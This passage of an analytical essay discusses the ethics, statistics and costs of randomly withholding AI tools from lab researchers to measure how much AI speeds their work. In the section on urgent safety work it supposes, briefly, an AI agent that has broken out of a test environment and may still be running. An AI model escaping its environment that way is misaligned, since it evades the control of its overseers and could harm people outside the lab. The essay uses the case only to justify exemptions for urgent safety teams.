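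An employer has more right than a doctor to give orders, and a month without AI is a mild order. But compulsion improves the estimate less than it seems to, because people forced to take part can use AI on a private phone, and the lab can't count them the way it can count refusals. Suppose 20% of staff refuse and the rest show an uplift of 2. If the true uplift among those who refused is between 2 and 5, and everyone takes equally long with AI, the uplift for the whole staff is between 2 and 2.6. A lab can publish that range, so voluntary participation is probably better for both the estimate and the staff.

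The lab can also ask people for consent before it hires them, when they may have other offers and can refuse more easily. That consent becomes outdated as AI improves and a month without it sets researchers back further, so the lab should ask again every year.

### Pay, reviews and authorship

At an uplift of 2, a researcher who goes without AI for one block loses about 4% of a year's output. The loss can't exceed a thirteenth of the year's output, or 7.7%, at any uplift, unless other work is held up. These losses are small, but a promotion can depend on a small difference. The lab can remove most of this risk by basing pay and promotion only on blocks with AI, excluding the block after an AI-free one, when people are catching up.

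Authorship is harder to protect. Suppose two researchers are developing a training method together, and one loses access to AI tools for October. The other finishes the experiments with AI agents and expects to be first author on the paper. If the two agree on the order of authors before the draw, the one without AI keeps their place. But the agreement may give too much credit to whoever did less of the work, so the two should be able to change it if both consent. No rule can compensate a researcher if a competitor at another company publishes the same result first.

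### Which research-ethics rules apply

In the United States, the main rules on research with human subjects are the Common Rule, which covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. In most states, a lab that pays for its own program is outside these rules. A few states go further, including Maryland, which applies the federal rules to all research on people there, whoever pays for it. California's law on consent to experiments covers medical experiments.

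Where the Common Rule applies, an institutional review board must approve the study unless it is exempt, and participants must be able to refuse without penalty. One exemption covers brief, harmless interventions, but four weeks without a researcher's main tools is probably too long to qualify.

In 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts nearly 700,000 of its users saw, relying on its general terms of use instead of asking for their consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 later printed an expression of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A company's study may still need ethics review if it involves an outside partner, since universities and research institutes often require review of their own staff's work. Paskov and colleagues, for example, submitted their interview study to their organisation's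 review board, which judged it exempt.

In Europe, data-protection law would apply because the program collects data about identifiable employees. Regulators there consider an employee's consent unlikely to be freely given, so a lab would usually need another legal basis for processing the data. German works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

The Declaration of Helsinki applies to medical research and is not a law, so a lab in San Francisco could probably withhold AI tools from its researchers at random without outside ethics review. Whether it treated them well would depend largely on its own rules.

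### The argument from equipoise

A well-known principle of medical ethics seems to rule out withholding programs altogether. The argument runs as follows.

1. Random assignment is ethical only if experts are genuinely uncertain which arm of the trial is better.
2. Researchers at frontier labs are confident that AI helps them, so they are no longer uncertain.
3. It is therefore unethical to withhold AI at random.

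Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment in a trial is better. Freedman argued that a strict version of this requirement would stop almost every trial. In that version, which he called theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two treatments is exactly balanced, so a hunch or the results from the first pair of patients are enough to upset it. He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires only that the expert community disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still take part, as long as competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also be likely to settle the disagreement if it succeeds.

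Freedman gave weight to a preference for one treatment only if it rested on public evidence that convinces the profession. By that standard, the case for AI is weaker than its users think. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and no lab has published a randomized comparison of its current agents with unaided work. However, Freedman also held that equipoise ends once no open-minded expert who knew the evidence would still prefer the other treatment. By late 2026 it is hard to imagine a research manager who would prefer to run a lab without AI, so the direction of the effect is probably no longer in doubt.

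The size of the benefit is still very uncertain, as the gap between Redwood Research's guess and the Anthropic staff's own reports shows. A researcher would prefer the same arm whether the true figure is 2 or 9, but learning which it is could change the judgment of whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, on which experts disagree.

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) that equipoise mixes up two principles. Under the honest null hypothesis principle, a trial needs a valuable question whose answer is unknown, and Miller and Brody would consider such a question enough to justify a trial. Under the no inferior treatment principle, nobody in a trial should get something known to be worse than the standard treatment. For example, a trial comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo has an honest null hypothesis if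 researchers don't know which works better. But the people who get the placebo receive inferior treatment, because other antidepressants are known to work. A withholding program is in the same position. Nobody knows whether uplift is above 4, but everyone expects people without AI to be worse off.

Miller and Brody accept the honest null hypothesis principle and reject the other principle as an absolute rule. They argue that doctors owe each patient an individual judgment about treatment, so a doctor who tossed a coin to choose a patient's medicine would be practising badly, even if the two medicines were equally good. They conclude that, since randomized trials are ethical, investigators can't have the same duties to participants as doctors have to patients.

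Miller and Brody also compare two studies that leave people with depression untreated for six weeks. One scans their brains to study the illness, and the other tests a new drug against a placebo. The risk from going untreated is the same, but defenders of equipoise may approve the first study and forbid the second. For both studies, they would require that risks with no benefit to the participant not be excessive and that the value of the knowledge justify them. Their earlier paper, *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), concludes that the doctrine should be abandoned.

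Defenders of equipoise reply that researchers can still owe participants a duty of care even though medicine and research have different aims. That dispute matters less for a lab, because the rule against inferior treatment comes from a doctor's duty to offer the best treatment known. A manager has no comparable duty to provide the best tools, and companies often buy the second-best software. Managers do owe their staff honesty, fair treatment and protection from serious harm, and Miller and Brody's standard is a better test of those duties than equipoise.

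If the value of the knowledge justifies the burden on staff, it matters who gets the knowledge. A lab that kept the results secret, or published them only when they made its product look good, would have a weaker claim on its staff's cooperation. The lab should promise in advance to publish the results or at least give them to an outside evaluator.

### Who bears the loss

In a drug trial, patients who receive an inferior treatment may stay ill. In a withholding program, most of the loss falls on the employer, which pays the same salary for less work, though researchers still lose a tool they value. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that trials record psychological effects and disrupted work in both groups, and warns that some harms may appear only after a tool is removed. Rules on pay, reviews and authorship shift more of the loss to the employer, but they don't make a month without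 the tool pleasant for researchers.

Paul Meier, whom Freedman quotes, thought that most people would accept a modest loss to learn something useful. Freedman doubted that enough patients, especially very ill ones, would be so altruistic. Healthy researchers on full pay, who may want to know the answer, seem more likely to accept such a loss.

### Objections to the experiment itself

Staff may object to random assignment even if they would accept either of the policies it compares. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports sixteen studies with 5,873 participants. People often rated a randomized comparison of two policies as inappropriate, although they thought it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone untested. Better-educated participants and professionals in the relevant field reacted the same way.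 Some seemed to think experts already knew, or should know, which policy worked. Others thought a policy needed consent if it applied to half of a group but not if it applied to everyone.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagree with this interpretation. In six studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst policy. Their account fits a withholding program better, since most researchers would object to working without AI even if everyone had to. Shortening the blocks without AI or paying people more would then help more than changing how the lab describes the random draw.

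If Meyer and colleagues are right, explaining the reasons for the trial should also help. A lab could show its staff how far METR's developers misjudged their own speed, which would make it harder to believe that anyone already knows whether the tool helps. It could also point out that a manager choosing the 20 people would probably pick those least able to complain.

### Designs for treatments that already work

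Medical researchers have several ways to test a treatment already known or believed to work, and the randomized withdrawal trial is the closest to a withholding program. Everyone first takes the drug, and researchers then randomly assign those who improve to continue or switch to a placebo. They measure how many relapse. Patients whose illness returns can leave the trial and resume treatment, which limits the harm of switching to the placebo.

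A lab could limit the loss in the same way, by returning the tools after, say, 30 working days and recording that the task took longer than that. The scheme for 200 researchers instead keeps an unfinished task AI-free until it is done, which could take months. Few people would drag out a ten-day task for six weeks to get AI back. Unlike a drug trial, a lab can't use a placebo, because everyone knows whether they have an agent. It also shouldn't keep only people who respond well to the treatment, as some drug trials do, because a trial limited to enthusiastic AI users would overstate the uplift for everyone else. Loss of practice can also inflate the measured uplift, much as withdrawal symptoms in a drug trial can look like a relapse.

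In a stepped introduction, every group eventually gets the treatment, but in random order. The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine this way from 1986, over about four years, because it could not vaccinate every infant at once. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a similar opportunity in companies' phased releases of AI products. Companies can't give a product to everybody at once, so randomizing the order would take little extra effort. The comparison ends when the last group receives the treatment, and researchers have to separate the treatment's effect from other changes over time. The design suits a new model better than tools that everybody already has, since a lab would first have to take those tools away from all its staff.

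Many medical trials also have an independent monitoring board, which looks at the results at set times and can stop the trial. Each look adds a chance of a false alarm. With five looks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is about 14%, so boards require stronger evidence at early looks. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if the estimated effect is at least 4.56 standard errors from zero, and the threshold falls to 2.04 by the last.

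A withholding program could not use this rule. If the true uplift were 2, the estimate in the scheme for 200 researchers would be about 4.7 standard errors from zero after one block and 8.5 after a quarter. The board would probably stop the program within two months because it had shown that AI helps, even though the lab wanted to know how much it helps and whether that amount was rising.

A monitoring board could still stop the program for other reasons. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting numerical limits in advance, including for dropout in each group. A lab might pause the draws if more than three of the 20 people left a block early, or if logs showed that more than a quarter of them were using AI. It could end the program if another year of data would not change any decision. The lab should not employ any of the board's members, and they should be free to say publicly that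 they have stopped the program.

Freedman thought monitoring boards didn't solve the doctor's ethical problem, because a doctor has a duty to find out which treatment is doing better and can't agree to remain ignorant. A research manager has no such duty, so the lab can reasonably keep interim results from managers, who might otherwise treat researchers without AI differently.

The Declaration of Helsinki allows a trial to give people a placebo, or nothing, in place of a proven treatment only if there are compelling scientific reasons and those people face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result. A lab that wants to measure the total effect of AI can easily give the scientific reason. Miller and Brody note that when a trial finds a new drug no worse than an old one, both may work or neither may. METR's comparison of two Anthropic models has the same limitation.

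The condition on harm is easy to meet for most researchers, who will at worst have a frustrating month. The Declaration protects participants, but withholding AI from a lab's safety researchers could also harm people outside the company.

### Urgent safety work

Suppose an AI agent has broken out of a test environment, and eight researchers are trying to find out what it did and whether it is still running. A computer then randomly assigns two of them to work without AI for four weeks. The two may have agreed to random assignment, but they can't consent on behalf of the people whom a delay might harm, so the lab should exempt the whole team.

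A senior person responsible for handling incidents could decide whether a team's work is urgent enough for an exemption, using a written test such as whether a few days' delay could cause serious harm outside the lab. Product launches and conference deadlines would not count. The team's manager should not decide, because managers have a reason to call everything urgent, and neither should the program's organisers, because every exemption makes their results less complete. The monitoring board could review the decisions each quarter. If an emergency begins during a block, the researchers should get their tools back immediately and apply for the exemption afterwards.

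The exemption should cover urgent work, not safety research in general. A lab that exempted all its safety teams could not compare safety and capabilities work as Chan and colleagues propose.

Exemptions can change the estimate a lot, depending on when the lab grants them and what it does with the data. Suppose a fifth of researchers do urgent work, which takes 12 days without AI and 4 with it. The others do ordinary work, which takes 9 days without AI and 6 with it.

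| Treatment of urgent work | Average days without AI | Average days with AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | 9.6 | 5.6 | 1.71 |
| Exempt before the draw | 9.0 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| Exempt after the draw and delete the data | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.61 |
| Exempt after the draw and count people as assigned | 8.0 | 5.6 | 1.43 |

Exempting people before the draw gives the correct uplift for ordinary work, 1.5 (9/6). Deleting the data of people exempted after the draw gives 1.61, which isn't the uplift for any group, because urgent work stays in the data for people with AI but is removed from the data for people without it. The error can also go the other way. If urgent work took 8 days with AI instead of 4, the uplift would be 1.5 for everyone, but the lab would measure 1.41 (9/6.4).

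Counting exempted people in the group the draw assigned them to gives 1.43, which is too low because a fifth of the people assigned to work without AI actually have it. The lab can correct for this with the formula for non-compliance, dividing the difference of 2.4 days by 0.8 to get a saving of 3 days, the correct figure for ordinary work. The lab should therefore close the list of exemptions before each draw.

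For work that is important but not urgent, the lab could lower the odds of losing AI instead of granting an exemption. If 40 of the 200 researchers had a one-in-36 chance in each block instead of one in nine, the lab would give each of their AI-free results four times the weight. The estimate would still cover their work, but that part of it would rest on only about 14 AI-free blocks a year.

### Terms of a consent agreement

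A defensible agreement between a lab and its researchers would include the following terms.

1. **Scope.** The lab lists the tools it withholds, explains why, and states the length of a block and the odds of losing AI once, twice or more in a year.
2. **Refusal.** Somebody outside management asks for consent each year and never tells managers who refused.
3. **Withdrawal.** Anyone can leave a block at any time without giving a reason, and gets their tools back the same day. The lab keeps the results up to that point.
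4. **Payment.** Everyone receives the same extra payment for a block without AI, and people who leave early receive a share for the days they completed.
5. **Reviews.** Pay and promotion decisions ignore AI-free blocks and the block after each one.
6. **Authorship.** Collaborators agree on the order of authors before the draw and can change it only if all of them consent.
7. **Monitoring.** The lab uses activity logs only to check whether people kept to the rules, does not show them to managers, and asks separately before recording anyone's screen.
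8. **Amnesty.** People who used AI when they shouldn't have can say so without penalty. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended this for trials of AI in general.
9. **Emergencies.** Anyone who needs AI to prevent serious harm can turn it back on at once and explain later.
10. **Oversight.** An independent board can stop the program, and the lab publishes the results whatever they show, along with the numbers of refusals, withdrawals and exemptions.

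## What withholding costs as the tools improve

The employer bears most of the loss from a withholding program, so a lab will want to know how large that loss could become. In a note to its May 2026 survey, METR warns that randomized trials might become increasingly expensive as AI tools improve, because finishing tasks without them takes ever more extra effort. That is true of METR's own trials, which assigned tasks, but the loss is capped in a program that withholds AI for a fixed share of time.

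### A fixed share of time

Suppose the lab decides that a share *f* of all research hours will pass without AI, however much or little people finish in them. A researcher produces 1 unit of work an hour without AI and *u* units with it, where *u* is the uplift. Over *H* hours, a lab that always uses AI produces *uH*. A lab that withholds it for a share *f* of those hours produces

(1 − *f*) × *uH* + *f* × *H*.

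This falls short of *uH* by *f*(*u* − 1)*H*. Dividing by *uH* gives

share of output lost = *f*(1 − 1/*u*).

The loss can never exceed *f*, because the worst that researchers can do in their AI-free hours is produce nothing.

### A fixed share of tasks

Now suppose the lab withholds AI from a share *p* of its tasks and insists that people finish all of them. Each of *n* tasks takes *t* hours with AI and *ut* hours without it. The total is

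(1 − *p*) × *nt* + *p* × *n* × *ut* = *nt* × (1 + *p*(*u* − 1)),

so work time rises by *p*(*u* − 1), which has no upper limit.

| Uplift | 5% of time withheld: output lost | 10% of tasks withheld: extra work time | 10% of tasks withheld: output lost if hours stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 30% | 23% |
| 12 | 4.6% | 110% | 52% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 490% | 83% |

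Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average uplift of 12. At that level, the 10% of tasks done by hand would take up 57% of everyone's working time. METR withheld AI from half of the tasks in its trials. A developer whose work took 20 hours by hand and two with AI would have spent 5.5 times as long on it as with AI on every task.

A lab that withholds AI for a fixed share of work time can also budget for the program without knowing its uplift from AI. If the uplift were 8 instead of 12, withholding AI for 5% of time would reduce output by 4.4% instead of 4.6%. Withholding it for 10% of tasks would increase total work time by 70% instead of 110%, so the lab would need to know the uplift, which the program is meant to measure, before it could budget.

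Withholding AI slows the whole lab less than it reduces researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. The scheme for 200 researchers withholds AI for 10% of research time, which reduces their output by 7.5% if AI quadruples it. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, algorithms then improve 3.8% more slowly. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the lab progresses 1.9% more slowly and falls about a week behind each year.

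### What a fixed share of time buys

The loss from withholding is capped, but the same AI-free time yields fewer finished results as AI improves. Suppose 200 researchers each work 60 days a quarter and AI is withheld for 5% of that time, or 600 working days. Suppose also that a typical piece of research takes five days with AI. At an uplift of 2, it takes ten days by hand, so the 600 days yield 60 results. At an uplift of 12, it takes 60 days by hand, so the same 600 days yield ten.

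To get 60 results again, the lab would have to withhold AI for 30% of research time and lose 27.5% of its output. So METR's warning does apply to a lab that wants the same number of finished AI-free results every quarter, as it would if it were tracking gradual change.

A lab can keep both the time lost to withholding and the number of results steady by choosing tasks according to how long they take without AI, as the scheme for 200 researchers does. But at an uplift of 12, a ten-day task takes someone with AI less than a day, so the trial would measure uplift on small tasks while most of the staff spent their time on larger ones.

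Short restrictions make the shortage of results worse. At an uplift of 12, a full day without AI produces what an AI user produces in 40 minutes. At the end of the day, a rater might be comparing the AI user's finished experiment with half a page of notes from the other researcher. If the lab counted only finished results, it would record one against zero and couldn't calculate the uplift. It would have to score intermediate steps or use longer periods.

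### Which uplift belongs in which formula

Both formulas treat uplift as one number. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) distinguished three kinds. Uplift on old tasks compares the time needed, with and without AI, for the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work they choose now that they have AI. Uplift in value compares how much their work is worth with and without AI, when they can choose different tasks in each case. If people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps, uplift in value lies between the other two.

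In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each kind of work.

- With AI, the engineer finishes four documents and four pull requests, worth 4.
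- Without AI, they finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, worth about 1.8. The uplift in value is 2.24.
- The day's work without AI would take 4.8 hours with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67.
- The day's work with AI would take 24 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.

If the lab withholds AI for a share of time and lets people change their plans, the formula should use the uplift in value. For this engineer, a 5% share reduces output by 2.8%. If the engineer has to keep to the mix of work planned with AI, the relevant uplift is 3 and output falls by 3.3%. The uplift of 3 also applies when a lab withholds AI from 10% of tasks drawn from current plans, which adds 20% to work time. Drawing tasks from the project plan prevents people from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but it also maximizes the work time added by withholding AI from a fixed share of tasks.

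The gap can be far wider for "Cadillac tasks", the term *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One author began building personal apps with Claude Code, which took minutes instead of months. He had built almost none before, so they can't have been worth months of his time. In such cases, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor.

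A lab shouldn't make anyone finish a Cadillac task by hand. Forcing the engineer in the earlier example to build the data viewer wastes 38 hours, which is more than the viewer was worth, so it's better to let them drop it. If people may drop tasks, the loss on each one is the smaller of the extra hours and the task's net value, so the loss from withholding AI on a fixed share of tasks has a ceiling after all. The lab still has to record dropped tasks as unfinished.

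Similar reasoning applies to self-reports. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from coding agents and cautioned that a tenfold time saving on AI-assisted tasks probably does not mean ten times as much value. An uplift of 12 is therefore probably too high for the time formula, but the error hardly affects the cost because of the ceiling.

### When colleagues are waiting

The formulas also assume that nobody else has to wait for a person without AI. Suppose a project has five parts, each done by a different researcher in ten working days with AI, and nobody can use the result until all five parts are ready. When the project starts, the lab takes AI away from 5% of its researchers, picked individually, for 20 working days. The chance that it picks at least one of the project's five researchers is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

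At an uplift of 2, the person without AI needs 20 days, and the project finishes ten days late. The average delay across all such projects is 2.3 days, or 23% of the planned time, which is about nine times the 2.5% loss of output calculated with the time formula. At an uplift of 12, the person finishes a sixth of their part during the block and needs another 8.3 days with AI to do the rest. The project is then 18.3 days late, and the average delay is 4.1 days.

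The four colleagues can do other work in the meantime, so the lab loses less output than these delays suggest. If people get their tools back when the block ends, the delay can't exceed the length of the block. If the person had to finish their part by hand, as the scheme for 200 researchers requires for registered tasks, the project would be 110 days late at an uplift of 12. That is another reason to return the tools after a fixed number of days.

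Picking whole teams would reduce the average delay, because the lab would hold up only 5% of projects instead of 23%. At an uplift of 2, the average would fall from 2.3 days to half a day. The lab would have to weigh this reduction against less precise estimates, since there would be fewer units. Before the draw, the lab could exempt people many teams depend on, such as an engineer who approves every large training run, and state that its result doesn't cover them.

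### Work that nobody can do by hand

Some tasks can't be done without AI. For example, a researcher might have agents read every transcript from a training run overnight, millions of pages, and report anything unusual. No team could do that by hand before the results stopped being useful, so the time without AI is effectively infinite, and so is the uplift on that task. The fixed-task formula can't be used in this case. In the fixed-time formula, 1/*u* falls to zero, and the lab loses exactly the share *f* of its output.

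The uplift in value stays finite, however. Suppose a researcher's month with AI is worth 10 units, 3 of which come from work that is impossible by hand. Without AI, the researcher would spend the month on other things worth 4 units. The uplift is 10/4, or 2.5, even though the work that is impossible by hand has no finite uplift on its own. To measure the uplift in value, raters have to score the whole month's work.

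A lab that times tasks should treat an unfinished task as a result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, scientists who didn't know which participants had AI judged whether each participant's output met criteria set in advance. Someone who never finished therefore counted as a failure instead of being dropped from the data. A lab could record the deadline, the days spent, the steps completed and whether the person ran out of time or found the task impossible. If a task takes two days with AI and someone without it has not finished after 30 days, the lab can report a more than 15-fold uplift on that task, but not an exact figure.

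It makes little sense to spend 30 days confirming that a task is impossible without AI. Before the draw, a rater could mark the tasks that nobody could do by hand. The lab could then leave them out of the experiment and report what share of its work they make up. For example, it might publish an uplift of 2 for 85% of its work and no figure for the other 15%. Researchers who dislike working without AI would have a reason to call every task impossible, so the lab should give a random sample of the marked tasks to people without AI for two days and see how far they get.

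### What a lab would decide differently

Measuring the uplift is worthwhile only if some possible result would change what the lab does. Chan and colleagues suggest that measures of automation might help a lab judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI's output and decide whether to spend more on safety research and oversight. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the safeguards that accompany the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy include recording critical activity in AI development, using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems, security research and systematic alignment assessments. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company planned to have taken specific steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. A lab with a similar policy therefore needs to know how soon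 it will reach its threshold.

In an invented example, a lab thinks its uplift is equally likely to be 4 or 9. On Cotra's assumptions, the lab would then be moving 1.5 or 2 times as fast as it would without AI. It can start extra security and monitoring now for $60 million, or wait. The expected loss from waiting is $10 million if the uplift is 4 and $160 million if it is 9.

| Choice | Cost if uplift is 4 | Cost if uplift is 9 | Average cost |
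|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Wait | $10 million | $160 million | $85 million |
| Measure uplift, then choose | $10 million | $60 million | $35 million |

Without a measurement, the lab should start now. Measuring the uplift would save it $25 million on average, because it would wait if the uplift turned out to be 4. The lab should therefore pay at most $25 million for the measurement.

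Suppose the lab's 200 researchers produce work worth $200 million a year. Running the four-week scheme all year would cost about $15 million at an uplift of 4 and $18 million at 9, so it would be worth the money, though not by much. But if task times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, a single block with 20 people would correctly tell an uplift of 4 from one of 9 more than 99% of the time, for about $1.3 million. The other twelve blocks would cost about $15 million and almost never change the decision.

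Even a precise estimate of uplift could lead the lab to the wrong choice, because spillover between colleagues and the assumptions that convert uplift into the lab's speed remain uncertain. If these uncertainties led to the wrong choice one time in ten, the measurement would be worth $17.5 million instead of $25 million. Adding more AI-free blocks would not fix this. If waiting cost $70 million even at an uplift of 4, the lab should start now whatever a trial found, so the trial would have no value for this decision.

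One block measures uplift only for the tools available that month. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends regular trials, ideally one every six months, and describes a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, as a bigger barrier than cost. In this example, a lab that ran one block every six months would spend about $2.5 million a year and could reliably detect a roughly 1.8-fold rise in uplift between blocks. Monthly blocks would be worth their higher price if the lab expected to be close to a threshold for much of the year, or if it had to divide staff between safety and capabilities work every quarter.

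### When AI obviously helps

When uplift is high, a lab doesn't need a trial to learn that AI helps, but it may need one to learn how much, which is what thresholds depend on. Kwa guesses that a lab's research would double in speed at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Cotra estimates that doubling the speed would currently take an uplift of about 10, partly because she counts training compute as a separate source of progress that AI doesn't speed up. An uplift of 2 would be below the threshold on both estimates and an uplift of 12 above it, but between 3.5 and 10, whether a lab had reached it would depend on which estimate is right.

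Some disputes are over differences too small for any trial to detect. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of a doubling. In Kwa's formula, accelerations of 1.97 and 2 correspond to uplifts of 3.43 and 3.53, a difference of about 3%. A full year of the scheme with 200 researchers would leave an uncertainty of about 8% either way, nearly three times that difference.

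On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A trial is now less useful to Anthropic for deciding whether the threshold applies. But the announcement relies on forecasts, and Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A published series of measured uplifts would give outsiders something to compare with those forecasts.

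The trend in uplift may be more useful than its level because it gives earlier warning. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened, and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores rise only once a lab has trained the better model, months after the research behind it. A withholding program measures how fast people work during the month it runs. If uplift went from 4 to 8 between two blocks, the lab would know before the resulting models existed, although it would still have to guess how much of the extra labour would turn into progress.

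The objection becomes stronger as uplift moves far past every plausible threshold. At an uplift of 50, Kwa's and Cotra's estimates would both put the lab well beyond a doubling, so little it could learn from work done without AI would change its decisions about that threshold. The lab would still want to know whether each new model speeds up research more than the last, but it could find out while losing less research time by comparing the new model with an older one.

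## Withholding only the newest model

A lab can run a milder trial that withholds only the newest model, so people in the withheld condition keep the one they used last quarter or last year. The trial measures how much the newest model helps compared with the older one. METR's November 2026 pilot made this comparison on a single task.

### Why the milder design is easier to run

If the newest model makes researchers 1.2 times as fast as the older one, those who go without it lose a sixth of their output (1 − 1/1.2). A lab that kept half of its researchers on the older model would therefore lose about 8% of its output. Taking all AI away from a tenth of them would reduce output by 9% if AI makes researchers 12 times as fast. The even split also provides nearly three times as much information per task as the one-in-ten split.

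The saving is smaller if successive models differ a lot. If the staff ratings that The Indian Express reported were right, going back from Anthropic's best internal model to Mythos 5 would halve a person's output.

Few researchers would refuse to spend a month with the tools they were using three months earlier, so this design also makes the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up trial less likely. Nobody has to relearn how to write code by hand, so lost practice doesn't inflate the measured effect. Cheating is harder too, because researchers can't reach an unreleased internal model from a private phone. The lab would still have to ban rival companies' newer public models, which may be better than the one its researchers are left with.

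The lab may be able to hide which model a person has, which is impossible when the alternative is no AI. Heavy users would probably guess within days, though, and the lab would have to disclose the concealment in the consent agreement. Raters are easier to blind, since AI writes much of the work in both groups.

A lab could get the comparison from a staged release if it drew the order at random and made the last group wait eight weeks. Outside researchers struggle to keep up with new models. One of the organisers of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues writes in an essay on METR's website that four frontier models launched during the trial. He says most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. He imagines a "continuous" trial that recruits new people as new models appear. A lab already employs its participants, so it would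 not need to recruit them.

The lab must keep the old model unchanged. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. A frontier lab can do this easily because it is its own provider, but it must also run the old model on enough machines to answer as fast as before.

### Multiplying the gains

A comparison between two models doesn't show how much either adds to unaided work. To estimate that, a lab can borrow chain-linking from price statistics, where economists compare each period with the one before and multiply the results. If *t*₀ is the time a task takes without AI and *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the times with four successive models, then

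uplift against no AI = (*t*₀/*t*₁) × (*t*₁/*t*₂) × (*t*₂/*t*₃) × (*t*₃/*t*₄) = *t*₀/*t*₄.

Each ratio in brackets is a link. If every link is 1.2, the uplift is 1.2⁴, or 2.07.

The errors in the links also accumulate. Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.07 on the log scale. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the total over four links has a standard error of √4 × 0.07, or 0.14. The log of 2.07 is 0.73, so the 95% interval is 0.73 ± 1.96 × 0.14 on the log scale, or about 1.6 to 2.7 as a ratio.

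Public trials don't yet give a reliable estimate of the total uplift from successive AI tools. METR's follow-up trial found an uplift of 1.22 for returning programmers using the tools of late 2025, and its pilot found a gain of 1.8 from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Their product is 2.2, but the first figure comes from programmers' own projects and the second from one fine-tuning script, and no trial has measured the step from the late-2025 tools to Opus 4.6.

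### When the gains don't multiply

The formula works only if *t*₁ is the same quantity in both places it appears. People change their work to suit a new model, which makes the old model look worse than it was. In this invented example, the first model helps only with coding and the second also helps with analysis.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with model 1 | Hours with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
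| One coding task | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One analysis | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Eight coding tasks and two analyses | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Two coding tasks and eight analyses | 100 | 90 | 50 |

While model 1 is the newest, researchers mostly code, and the lab measures a link of 1.67 (100/60). When model 2 arrives, they turn to analysis, and the lab measures a link of 1.8 (90/50). Multiplying the links gives an uplift of 3.0, but the true uplift is 2 for any mixture of work, because model 2 halves the time for every task compared with having neither model. If the lab had tested model 2 on the earlier mixture, it would have measured a link of 1.2 (60/50), and multiplying the links would have given the correct uplift of 2.

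Tools built for the newest model cause a similar error. Suppose a team builds a system that lets the newest model run experiments unattended for six hours. The older model fails after one hour, so anyone using it in that system does worse than they did last quarter. The lab should therefore freeze the old model along with the prompts and tools that people used with it.

A chain can also underestimate the true uplift. According to the essay on METR's website, useful tools built on a new model may take months to appear, and 40% of the participants in the biology trial never uploaded an image to their AI model. If a lab measures each model only in its first weeks, no link in the chain includes what people gain by learning to use that model better before the next one arrives. If each of the four models became 10% more useful this way, the true uplift would be about 3.0 instead of 2.07.

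### Drift in price indexes and drug trials

Price statisticians call the first of these errors chain drift. When a shop halves the price of washing powder for a week, people stock up, so the fall counts heavily in the index. When the price goes back up, they buy little, so the rise counts for less. A weekly chained index can therefore end lower than it began, even though every price is back where it started.

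A common remedy is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the change measured on the old basket of goods and the change measured on the new one. For model 2 this gives √(1.2 × 1.8) = 1.47, which lowers the chain from 3.0 to 2.45, still too high. According to *Reliability of Ideal Indexes* (2022), none of the widely used formulas, including Fisher's, guarantees that a chained comparison agrees with a direct one.

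*Scanner data in inflation measurement* (2020) notes that methods that compare many periods at once can solve the problem, though most statistical agencies were still chaining month by month. A lab could similarly give a few researchers the model from a year earlier, which tests several links together without taking AI from anybody. *Tests for price indices in a dynamic item universe* (2018) explains that finding out whether a chain has drifted requires comparing it with the direct index, which for a lab is a comparison with people who have no AI.

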